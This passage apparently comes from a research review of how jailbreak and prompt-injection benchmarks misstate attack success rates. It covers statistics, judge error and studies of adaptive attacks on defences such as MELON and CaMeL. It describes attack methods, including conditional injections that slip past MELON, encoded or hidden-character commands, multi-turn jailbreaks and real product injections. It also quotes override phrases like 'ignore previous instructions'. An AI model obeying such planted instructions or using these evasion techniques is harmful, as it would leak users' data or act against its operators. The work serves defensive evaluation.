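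It makes more sense to take a separate maximum for each target than one overall. A thief who wants the assistant to pay a false invoice gains nothing from running up its computing bill, so the 60% is irrelevant to him. Each maximum should include only the techniques that the target's attackers can use, because some attackers lack the access or money for the best one.

Missing attack classes weaken a claim about the worst-case success rate more than a claim about the average. If untested attacks make up 1% of deployed attacks, including them can raise the average success rate by at most one percentage point. But those attacks could succeed every time, which would make the worst-case rate 100%.

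In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured how far average and worst case can diverge within a single kind of attack, using 100 HarmBench requests and three small open-weight models. In bijection learning, one of their attacks, the attacker teaches the model a made-up code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They ran 36 versions of this attack, varying the number of letters the code changed and the number of examples. They also ran nine versions of PAIR, with three styles of persuasion and up to three rounds of rewriting. The table's last column gives the share of requests on which at least one version succeeded.

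| Attack and model | Average version | Best version | Any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |

A benchmark that included only one middling version of bijection learning would have made Llama-3.1-8B look very safe. However, in the last column, the judge has up to 36 chances to make a mistake on each request. If it wrongly flagged 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, it would mark about 30% of requests as broken even if no attack had worked. Errors on that scale seem unlikely for Llama, because 24 of the 36 versions produced no recorded success in 2,400 attempts. None of the models is close to the current frontier, so the gaps may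 differ in size for frontier models.

Repeated attempts can also raise a score. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They chose 392 because an earlier paper sampled that many answers per request for its own attack but only one for GCG, then compared their success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova's team also sent 160 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B without any jailbreak, sampling 50 answers to each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on the same requests, the best reached 88%, though with a different judge.

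### Sampling error and coverage error

If an attack fails 40 times out of 40, its true success rate may still be above zero. The usual one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which 40 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{40}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/40}\approx 7.2\%$$

This limit applies only to attacks like the 40 in the sample. If 30% of deployed attacks belong to untested classes, the overall limit is far higher, and a larger sample barely lowers it:

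| Failed attempts, with no success | Limit for attacks like those tested | Limit overall, with 30% untested |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 35.1% |
| 520 (the size of AdvBench) | 0.57% | 30.4% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 30.1% |

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found published evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often with little explanation of how the researchers had chosen them. Even with 150 prompts, 75 successes give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 41.7% to 58.3%, which is too wide to separate many pairs of models.

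The calculation also treats every attempt as independent, while benchmark prompts often come in families of near-copies. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. For families of $k$ prompts whose results have correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts count as only about 153 independent prompts, and the limit for similar attacks rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. By the same reasoning, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one to the last reply, has made one attempt for statistical purposes. A repeat would need a fresh start, for instance with a different expert.

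Beyer and colleagues argue that problems affect the whole evaluation procedure, from the choice of prompts to the judge. They ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable settings, such as slightly different conversation formatting or lower numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message. They also used two popular judges to assess more than five million answers. The resulting success rates differed between judges by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and 24 for particular models.

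Most of these problems are errors in $p_i$ for attacks that researchers tested, so they would remain even if a benchmark covered every class. Coverage error adds to them. Beyer and colleagues also raise coverage, objecting that the usual data sets consist mainly of short, repetitive English requests with no follow-up. They suggest that this narrowness helps explain why putting a request in the past tense or translating it can work as an attack.

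### Dataset misalignment and metrics misalignment

The gap between a benchmark and what it stands for is an old problem in machine learning. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) draws on 107 papers that criticise evaluations in fields from computer vision to recommender systems. It distinguishes a task, such as recognising images, from a learning problem, which is a particular dataset and metric. A benchmark is a learning problem that people use to judge progress on a task. A result is internally valid if it is correct for the learning problem, and externally valid if it also holds for the wider task. Here, "HarmBench with its classifier" is a learning problem, and "resisting attacks" is the task.

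Liao and colleagues trace failures of external validity to the dataset or the metric. Their best example of dataset misalignment is programs that seemed good at detecting a collapsed lung on X-rays, but had partly learned to detect the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by over 20% on clinically relevant cases. For metrics misalignment, they cite BLEU, an automatic score for translations that sometimes ranks systems in a different order than human readers do.

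Iyer and colleagues apply both ideas to attack benchmarks. They classify missing techniques that existing benchmarks could easily add as dataset misalignment, which in the formula means that $b_i$ differs from $w_i$. They classify service disruption as metrics misalignment because the benchmarks don't measure how much an attack disrupts service, and adding more cases wouldn't fix that. If a researcher added OverThink to HarmBench, the classifier would record every attempt as a failure, and the reported ASR would fall even though the attack works.

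Iyer and colleagues also put model-internals attacks under metrics misalignment, because testing them requires access to the model's internals. That grouping doesn't fit the framework well, because access is a condition of running the test, while a metric only turns the results into a score.

### Training against known attacks

Developers can train against the attacks in a public benchmark. Suppose the company in the invented example does this and lowers the success rate of both disguised requests and planted instructions to 2%. The benchmark average falls by 85%, from 13% to 2%. Attacks on running costs still succeed 60% of the time, so the true average falls by only 31%, from 28% to 19.4%. The assistant is safer, but the benchmark now understates the true average by 17.4 points, up from 15.

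The model R2D2 is an example of uneven protection. Mazeika and colleagues trained it against GCG, which searches for text that makes a model begin its answer with a set phrase of agreement. According to Beyer and colleagues, the training also worked fairly well against AutoDAN, which aims for the same kind of opening. R2D2 remained vulnerable to PAIR, which depends much less on a fixed opening. A test using only GCG and similar attacks would have missed this weakness.

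Some evidence suggests that reusing a test is not a major concern. Liao and colleagues report that a decade of reuse caused little or no overfitting on well-known benchmarks such as ImageNet, or in more than 100 prediction contests. But those studies mostly tested whether programs coped with new examples of the same kind. Nobody chose the new photographs to defeat the program, as an attacker would.

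### When a narrow score is good evidence

A narrow benchmark can be sound evidence for a narrow claim, which is how Kaur defends benchmarks. If a model gave harmful answers to 1 in 100 prompts of a certain kind, a test of 520 independent prompts would find no harmful answers only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the test would come back clean 59.4% of the time, so a clean result would be weak evidence against that rate. Comparing two models is harder still. AdvBench would detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% only 22.6% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

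A developer with a clean result on AdvBench could therefore report a 95% upper limit of 0.57% for similar plain requests, provided the prompts are close to independent. The developer would need further evidence to say that the model resists attacks in general. Similarly, Chang and colleagues point out that a prompt-injection defence's result on one benchmark doesn't necessarily show that it covers other kinds of injection. Kaur adds that a failed attack is informative only if it would have succeeded against an unsafe model. Developers can check this by running the same attack on a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that they almost never publish the result.

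Small samples can also be enough when the effect is large. Beyer and colleagues accept that 50 prompts were plenty to show that attacks adapted to particular models could reach very high success rates. A single reproducible success can prove that a weakness exists, whatever mix of attacks the benchmark uses.

Robustness may also carry over from tested classes to untested ones. For example, a rule that an agent can't pay a new recipient without the user's approval stops an unauthorised payment whether the instruction came from a web page, an image or a persuasive colleague, but it doesn't stop an attack that makes the model give a needlessly long answer. R2D2 shows that carry-over can be partial even within safety bypass, so developers would have to show that it happens for the classes in question.

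Testing many models on two classes can show whether those that do well on one also do well on the other. Liao and colleagues describe such correlations for images. Models that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on CIFAR-10, another set of everyday images, but not on chest X-rays. They expect results to carry over less the more two problems differ. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* applies a similar design to prompt injection, using the same scoring procedure for two attack surfaces.

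### How uneven samples can overstate risk

Under the weighting formula, a benchmark that gives too much room to the most effective attacks will also overstate the success rate attackers achieve in practice. A paper can overstate it too by publishing only the best version of its attack. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, the best version has a success rate of 81%, five times the average over all 36 versions. Maple and colleagues want papers to report both the best and average rates, along with the share of requests for which at least one version succeeds.

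Some prompts labelled harmful are also fairly innocent, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence about a model's safety. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the 160 requests from the study of 17 jailbreaks, where models had complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

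Lenient judges add to the problem, most of all when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of real successes and a share $f$ of failures, the expected ASR is

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

If the true ASR is 1% and a judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the reported ASR will be about 5.9%, nearly six times too high, and most of the recorded successes will be errors. A comparison between two systems can still be unfair when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but one gets an ASR of 46% and the other 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

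### Choosing the weights

Weighting every class equally doesn't solve the problem, because there is no more reason to think attackers use each class equally often than to think their choices match researchers' interests. An average success rate also depends on how many useless attacks the benchmark includes.

The bijection results for Llama-3.1-8B show how large this effect can be. Leaving out the 24 versions that never worked would raise the average from 2.7% to 8.1%, though the model and the successful attacks would be the same. The best version would still succeed 17% of the time, and the attack as a whole would break 43% of the requests.

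If developers published a success rate for each class, with the number of attempts and the judge's error rates, operators could weight the classes to suit their own products. They could also see which classes have no published rate.

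## Experiments with attacks the benchmark left out

The formulas show how a missing class of attack could distort a score. Researchers can test whether it does by changing only the attack and keeping the model and the defence the same. In most such experiments since 2025, defences that had looked nearly perfect did much worse. Some failed against a kind of attack the benchmark lacks and others because the attacker tried harder, but many experiments change both the kind of attack and the attacker's effort.

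### Forty rewritten cases

Chang and colleagues listed nine ways in which prompt injections differ, then tested whether the less common forms change a defence's results. They took all 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and drew one attacker goal at random for each. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, then rewrote every case to give the attack three of the less common properties: it depended on a condition, concerned the same topic as the user's request, and altered only the content of the agent's work, not its choice of tools. An automated check accepted 35 of the rewritten cases on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

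The researchers ran both sets on a cheaper model, GPT-5.6-Luna, first without a defence and then with each of four:

- **CaMeL** has one model plan the task and a second model handle untrusted data, and it enforces rules on tool calls.
- **MELON** runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the same tool calls appear, they probably came from planted text.
- **A DeBERTa detector**, a small classifier, looks for injected instructions.
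- **PromptArmor** has a language model find and delete injected instructions before the agent reads them.

None of the original attacks worked on Luna, with or without a defence. The rewritten ones did, and Chang and colleagues found much the same when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B:

| Defence | Successful rewritten attacks, Luna | Successful rewritten attacks, Llama | User tasks completed under attack, Llama |
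|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 14 of 40 |
| CaMeL | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 10 of 40 |
| PromptArmor | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 14 of 40 |
| DeBERTa detector | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 9 of 40 |
| MELON | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 40 |

SecAlign-70B, a separate model that Meta trained to resist injection, also went from no successful attacks to seven.

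The rise from zero to seven successes on Luna is unlikely to be chance. If the rewriting had made no difference, each success would have been equally likely to fall on the original or the rewritten version of a case, and there would have been only a 1 in 128 chance of all seven falling on the rewritten versions. The true rate is still uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 40 is about 9% to 32%. The zero on the originals is also compatible with a true rate of up to 7.2%.

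Most differences between defences are too small to interpret. On Luna, one more attack succeeded with MELON than with no defence, which is no reason to think MELON makes an agent less safe. Four fewer succeeded with PromptArmor than with no defence. That result alone would be weak evidence for PromptArmor, but it is more convincing because successful attacks also fell by eight on Llama and by 13 on GPT-4o mini, from 18 to five.

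The original cases could not have shown any of this on Luna, because all the defences tied at zero. An operator would also have had no security reason to choose between PromptArmor and CaMeL, which differ greatly in how many user tasks the agent completes. On the rewritten cases, Luna completed 36 of the 40 user tasks with PromptArmor, 16 with the DeBERTa detector and 11 with CaMeL.

Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly because the original attacks never worked on it, so its result could only stay the same or get worse in the next test. The other two models make this less of a concern, since successful attacks rose from two to ten on undefended Llama and from none to 18 on GPT-4o mini. However, all three models were tested in the same simulated office, and each figure comes from a single run.

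A bigger problem is that the rewriting changed three properties at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. It may also have changed how hard the attacker's job was. Getting an agent to put a misleading sentence in its answer takes fewer steps than getting it to email every file in an account, so some of the new attacks may have succeeded because their goals were easier to achieve. Chang and colleagues present the shifts as descriptive comparisons and don't claim that the three properties caused them.

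MELON's result has a plausible mechanism, similar to the one that lets conditional instructions get past a test with a known answer. When MELON masks the user's request, the condition isn't met, so the planted instruction does nothing in the second run. The two runs then look different, as they would for a document with no planted instruction.

### One attack with many settings

The study in which Maple and colleagues ran many versions of PAIR and bijection learning also introduces two measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) expresses how far the best setting stands above the average one:

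$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

A VSM of 0 means that all settings work equally well, and a value near 1 means that only a few work. The VSM was 0.31 and 0.43 for PAIR on the two models tested, and between 0.80 and 0.86 for bijection learning on three. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. It exceeded the success rate of the best single setting by 18 and 19 percentage points for PAIR, and by 19, 26 and 33 points for bijection learning.

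Settings that never work lower the average and so raise the VSM. Without them, the VSM for bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B falls from 0.84 to 0.52.

Maple and colleagues interpret the gap between Union Coverage and the best setting as a sign that different settings break different requests. But trying more settings also means making more attempts. Their PAIR results, broken down by style of persuasion and number of rounds, make it possible to compare the two explanations:

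| What the attacker tries | Prompts per request | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best style, one round | 1 | 24% | 35% |
| All three styles, one round each | 3 | 48% | 66% |
| An average style, three rounds | up to 3 | 59% | 67% |
| The best style, three rounds | up to 3 | 69% | 75% |
| All three styles, three rounds each | up to 9 | 88% | 93% |

An attacker limited to three prompts did better by persisting with the best style than by trying each style once. Even an average style, used for three rounds, did at least as well as trying each style once. Most of the apparent benefit of varying the style could therefore come from making repeated attempts.

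The single-round results support this suspicion. On Mistral-7B the three styles succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. If those successes were scattered over the requests at random, the three together would reach

$$1-0.81\times 0.83\times 0.76\approx 49\%$$

The actual figure was 48%. Three unrelated tries would have done about as well, so the result doesn't show that each style has its own set of vulnerable requests. Running one style three times from a fresh start would have been a useful control, but Maple and colleagues deliberately used only one run per setting.

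Their bijection results are odder, because the most successful setting on all three models used a code that left all 26 letters unchanged. By the paper's definition, the harmful request therefore arrived in ordinary spelling after one or more examples. Together, the six settings without any coded letters succeeded on 95 of the 100 requests on Mistral-7B, 83 on Qwen3-0.6B and 31 on Llama-3.1-8B. The 30 settings that changed letters added only five, two and 12 more, respectively.

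Without results for the plain requests, which the MLCommons benchmark does collect, it's impossible to know how many of these successes needed an attack. The gap between one setting and all settings is real, but on each model less than half of it depends on the technique the attack is named after.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of defences against new attacks. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published or commercial defences, adapting their methods to each one. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

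The experiments used four attack methods. A gradient attack calculates which changes to the text would help it succeed, and a reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks. A search attack keeps the most promising candidates and has a language model vary them. The fourth method was a public competition with more than 500 participants. In all four, the attacker sees how the defended system responds and uses that in the next attempt.

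| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording marks or repeats trusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% for both |
| Optimised wording discourages harmful answers | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector screens the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% for all three |
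| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

For three of these defences, results from different attacks can be compared on the same benchmark. AgentDojo's built-in attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely exploited the scoring.

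The successful attacks weren't always of a kind that AgentDojo lacked. The paper's example of a successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presents the attacker's task as something the agent must finish before it can do the user's. AgentDojo's standard wrapper makes a similar claim. In that case the search found better wording for an idea the benchmark already contained and adapted it to the user's task and the workspace.

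The result for the MELON defence is closer to a case of a missing class. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When the researchers gave it the paper and the code, it soon found conditional attacks, which told the agent to ignore the instructions if it was only summarising a file, and its success rate rose to 95%. The rewritten AgentDojo cases also seem to exploit this weakness, which the two teams found by different methods. But the 19-point increase came from a better-informed attacker as well as a different form of attack.

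The results don't rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, on the principle that a defence isn't secure if a few days of rented hardware can break it. Against the detectors, the search attack received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider might not have. The figures therefore show that the defences can be beaten, but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a limited way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

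On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Automated search therefore misses attacks that people can find, but a typical participant may not be better than the search, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of people broke it.

### Newer tests and the attacker's budget

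*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds the same pattern with other attackers. It runs several defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B, in AgentDojo and compares the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defences against the fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them reached success rates of up to 50%. The paper attributes part of the problem to training examples that cover too few strategies. *PIArena* (2026), a platform that connects many attacks and defences, likewise reports that defences effective on one benchmark often fail on others.

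*AutoDojo* (2026) generates new injections for each defence and again finds much weaker protection than fixed attacks suggest. It also shows that a fixed attack may reveal little about a defence on a recent model. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, so any defence added to the model was bound to look excellent.

New attacks aren't always stronger, though. Against some weak defences, AutoDojo's injections did worse than the fixed attack. AutoDojo requires each new injection to differ from all the old ones, so it can't reuse wording that already works. A benchmark that replaced its familiar attacks with new ones could therefore make a weak defence look better.

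None of these comparisons isolates the attacker's effort. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) comes closer by limiting how many times the attacker may query the model. Its most robust defender was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, attacked by another copy of itself. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 13% with 150 queries to 34% with the largest budget. The defender and the kind of attacker were the same in both tests, so the extra 21 points can't come from a new class in the benchmark.

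The same paper reran the 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used. An attack from an existing public toolkit broke two of them, and the paper's own attack broke six with 25 queries to the model. A difference of four scenarios is too small to establish that the newer attack is better, and the paper says adaptive attacks are hard to compare because reproducible code is lacking. If developers find that adaptive attacks rarely break their defence, the reason may only be that they used a poor attacker.

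*RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injection, tried an automated attacker that learns from its successes. The attacker never had enough successes to learn from, so the paper did not count the result as evidence of robustness. It limited its claims to fixed attacks and described resistance to adaptive ones as an open question.

### One prompt against a conversation

Most of the jailbreak benchmarks send a single prompt, whereas a real user can reply to a refusal. Xu and colleagues compared 13 attacks on ten models, including one, ActorBreaker, that leads up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation. All the attacks had goals from HarmBench, so any difference in their results doesn't come from easier requests.

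| Model | ActorBreaker | Average of the other 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 53% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.5% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 73% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.5% | 61% |

A test without conversational attacks would have made o1-mini and Qwen2.5-Max look much safer than they were, but it would have made almost no difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Conversations weren't always the most effective attack. ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and hides it inside an ordinary task, succeeded 68.5% of the time on o1-mini and 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

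A conversation also gives the attacker more attempts, but effort alone doesn't seem to explain ActorBreaker's results. On Llama-3-8B, it used about 82,000 tokens per goal and succeeded 68% of the time, while PAIR used about 74,000 and succeeded 37% of the time. ActorBreaker also beat PAIR on seven of the ten models. Xu and colleagues suggest that safety training consists mostly of short exchanges, which would leave models less prepared for long conversations. Since they measured token use on only one model, the comparison of effort may not hold for the others.

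*Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report by Conley and Chang (2026), covers 15 newer closed commercial models, each tested with about 2,000 single prompts and 470 multi-turn attacks. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if customers decide that simple tests aren't enough.

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
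| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

The order of the models differs considerably between single prompts and conversation. Nova 2 Lite has a higher attack success rate than Gemini 3 Pro under single prompts but the lowest of all 15 models in conversation. The two versions of Grok, which differ in their reasoning setting, are 10 points apart under single prompts and 45 points apart in conversation, so the single-prompt results alone understate how much that setting matters.

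The drop for the Amazon models also shows a weakness in the comparison. An attacker can open a conversation with a prompt that works on its own, so extra turns can't by themselves make a model safer. The lower rates must come from differences in the requests, the methods or the counting. The report compares single-turn and multi-turn results for each model, but not for the same request. The multi-turn rate is also calculated per attack, and conversations contain nearly five attacks on average, so it isn't the chance that a persistent user eventually succeeds.

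Conley and Chang acknowledge that their prompts overrepresent difficult material and that the rates don't describe how often such attacks happen. They also cite a 2025 academic study by Singhania and colleagues, which found that models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one. That increase is relative (a rise from 10% to about 17%, for example) and far smaller than the largest jumps in Cisco's table.

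### Where protection carried over

Omissions from a benchmark matter less if models that resist one kind of attack usually resist others. Xu and colleagues' tests of ten models provide some evidence that they do. Across those models, the average success rate of the 12 other attacks correlated at about 0.7 with ActorBreaker's success rate. The three models with the lowest averages, o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also the three on which ActorBreaker worked least often, so a narrow test would have correctly identified the more robust group.

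It would have been less useful for ranking models within that group or for predicting any one attack's success rate. Of the three, o1-mini had the lowest average but was the easiest for ActorBreaker to break. LLM-Adaptive, a search attack with access to output probabilities, never succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max, while ActorBreaker succeeded 73% of the time. The correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only ten models.

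Xu and colleagues tested defences in the same way and reported what proportion of an attack's success rate each defence removes. A defence that cuts the rate from 80% to 20%, for example, removes 75% of it. The table gives this figure for three defences, first on Mistral-7B and then on Llama-3-8B. Hidden State Guard checks the model's internal activations for signs of an attack, Circuit Breakers retrains the model, and LlamaGuard is a separate model that screens prompts.

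| Attack | Hidden State Guard | Circuit Breakers | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 96%, 97% | 47%, 76% | 25%, 0% |
| CipherChat (coded text) | 100%, 100% | 60%, 100% | 90%, 22% |
| ActorBreaker (conversation) | 32%, 46% | 63%, 24% | 21%, 52% |
| Multijail (other languages) | 20%, 49% | 86%, 78% | 87%, 72% |

Hidden State Guard is the clearest example of protection that carries over from one attack to others. On both models, it cut the success of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96%, although those attacks use methods as different as codes, persuasion and rearranged text. A benchmark made up of any one of the 11 would have given a fair idea of how well the defense stops the other ten. But it would have missed the two exceptions, attacks through conversation and attacks in other languages, which ordinary users can easily try.

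On each model, Circuit Breakers cut the success rates of 11 attacks by more than half. The exceptions on Mistral were PAIR and an attack that splits requests into fragments, and on Llama they were ActorBreaker and requests disguised as code. So a defence may have different weak spots on different models. The attacks in this test were existing, general-purpose ones. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Circuit Breakers, it succeeded every time. Resistance to a broad selection of known attacks is useful, but it doesn't predict resistance to an attacker who can practise on the defence.

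There is some evidence that models can be trained to resist that kind of attacker too. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a method that trains models to ignore irrelevant text around a task. The method reduced the success of injections on three benchmarks, including one not used in training. It also resisted an attacker trained directly against the protected model better than a similar training method did. The injections were in a single prompt, without tools or a conversation, so the result doesn't yet apply to agents.

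The most complete success comes from a much simpler defence, a filter in ordinary program code that checks each answer before the user receives it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds and learned from its failures. The filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their default safety settings, revealed all the secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed them all, but took longer.

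Such a filter only has to recognise the secret, not the attack, which is probably why new wording made no difference. It therefore suits a password or an access key better than a customer's medical history, which can be paraphrased in many ways. It also protects only against information exfiltration, so it would take a separate test to find out whether the same agent can be tricked into sending money.

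## What attacks on deployed systems show

Laboratory experiments show which attacks can work, but not which kinds occur in products and everyday use. To find out, researchers have examined published demonstrations, public websites, security advisories and users' bug reports. These sources include several kinds of attack that the widely used benchmarks leave out, but which kinds are common varies from source to source.

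### Six attacks on real products

Chang and colleagues applied their nine distinctions to six publicly documented prompt injections against real systems:

| Product | How the attack works | Difference from a typical benchmark attack |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP, which connects agents to the code-hosting site GitHub | The attacker posts an issue in a public repository. When a user asks an agent to resolve it, the agent copies information from private repositories into a public proposal. | None |
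| Claude with an added skill, a file of instructions for a task | Someone adds invisible characters to a legitimate skill about security. Claude reads them as an order to run a command. | Hidden |
| A command-line assistant on a Mac | A spreadsheet cell holds an instruction that takes effect when the user asks about a particular customer. The assistant's answer then includes data from other rows, in a form that makes the terminal program send it out. | Conditional |
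| Claude controlling a computer | The user asks Claude to follow set-up instructions in a PDF. One of them is a harmful command in encoded form. | Encoded |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A document about Albert Einstein gets Copilot to ask whether its summary was helpful. Either answer makes Copilot store an instruction that affects later conversations. | Conditional, with a lasting effect |
| Devin, a coding agent | One web page gets Devin to put its files on a local server, and a second gets it to open the server to the internet. | Split in two |

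Only the GitHub attack has all five properties that are most common in benchmarks: it is visible, in one piece, readable, unconditional and without lasting effect. Four of the other attacks lack one of these properties, and the Copilot attack lacks two.

Chang and colleagues deliberately chose cases that differ from one another, so their selection was bound to include unusual forms of attack, however rare these are. It therefore doesn't show that five out of six real attacks take an unusual form. The cases are also demonstrations, so they don't show that criminals have used these methods.

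A single case can still expose a weakness in a test. Claude rejected the harmful command when it appeared in the PDF as plain text, but the encoded version worked. A test that used only readable instructions would have made Claude look resistant to this attack.

Some benchmarks would miss the spreadsheet attack for a different reason. The assistant only writes an answer, and the terminal program sends the data, so InjecAgent's scoring rule for data theft would count the attack as failed.

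### Planted instructions on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, from about half of a large public crawl made in October 2025, for text that gives orders to AI systems. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches to exclude articles and tutorials that only discuss such attacks. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two databases of internet-facing servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (a host is roughly one website).

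They then sorted the injections by purpose. One text can have several purposes, so the rows overlap:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce useless output or otherwise disrupt it | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
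| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

The most common purpose falls under service disruption by indirect injection, a cell on Iyer and colleagues' map that none of the six benchmarks covers. Most of these texts contain instructions to produce useless output, such as random numbers. One template, found on 1,018 hosts, instructs the model to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, which could also run up costs.

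However, many of the people responsible are probably site owners trying to keep AI systems away from their content. Site operators' own material contains 78.4% of the injections. At least 1,617 hosts have both disruptive and protective injections, because the host counts for the two types (1,864 and 1,795) add up to 1,617 more than the total number of hosts. It is debatable whether these texts count as attacks, but the owner's motive makes little difference to a user whose agent returns random numbers.

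The typical injection author therefore differs from the attacker in InjecAgent, who leaves a review on somebody else's website. Only 1.4% of the injections are in user comments and similar posts. Another 20.1% are in material that third parties place on a platform, such as job advertisements.

About 70% of the injections are in places that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the page's code or the headers sent with it. Most injection benchmarks use visible text. But a hidden instruction matters only if it reaches the model, and a program that extracts only a page's readable text may discard it.

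Even planted instructions that reach a model rarely work. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages that contained such instructions, giving them the pages in four formats. Smaller models obeyed the planted instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

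The search method is also more likely to find familiar wording. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task directly, which is unsurprising because the search phrases include "ignore previous instructions". The text in the GitHub attack looked like an ordinary issue, so the search would probably have missed it. The 13 attempts to obtain secrets are therefore a minimum. A web crawl also contains few emails or shared documents, where a thief would have more reason to plant text than on a public page.

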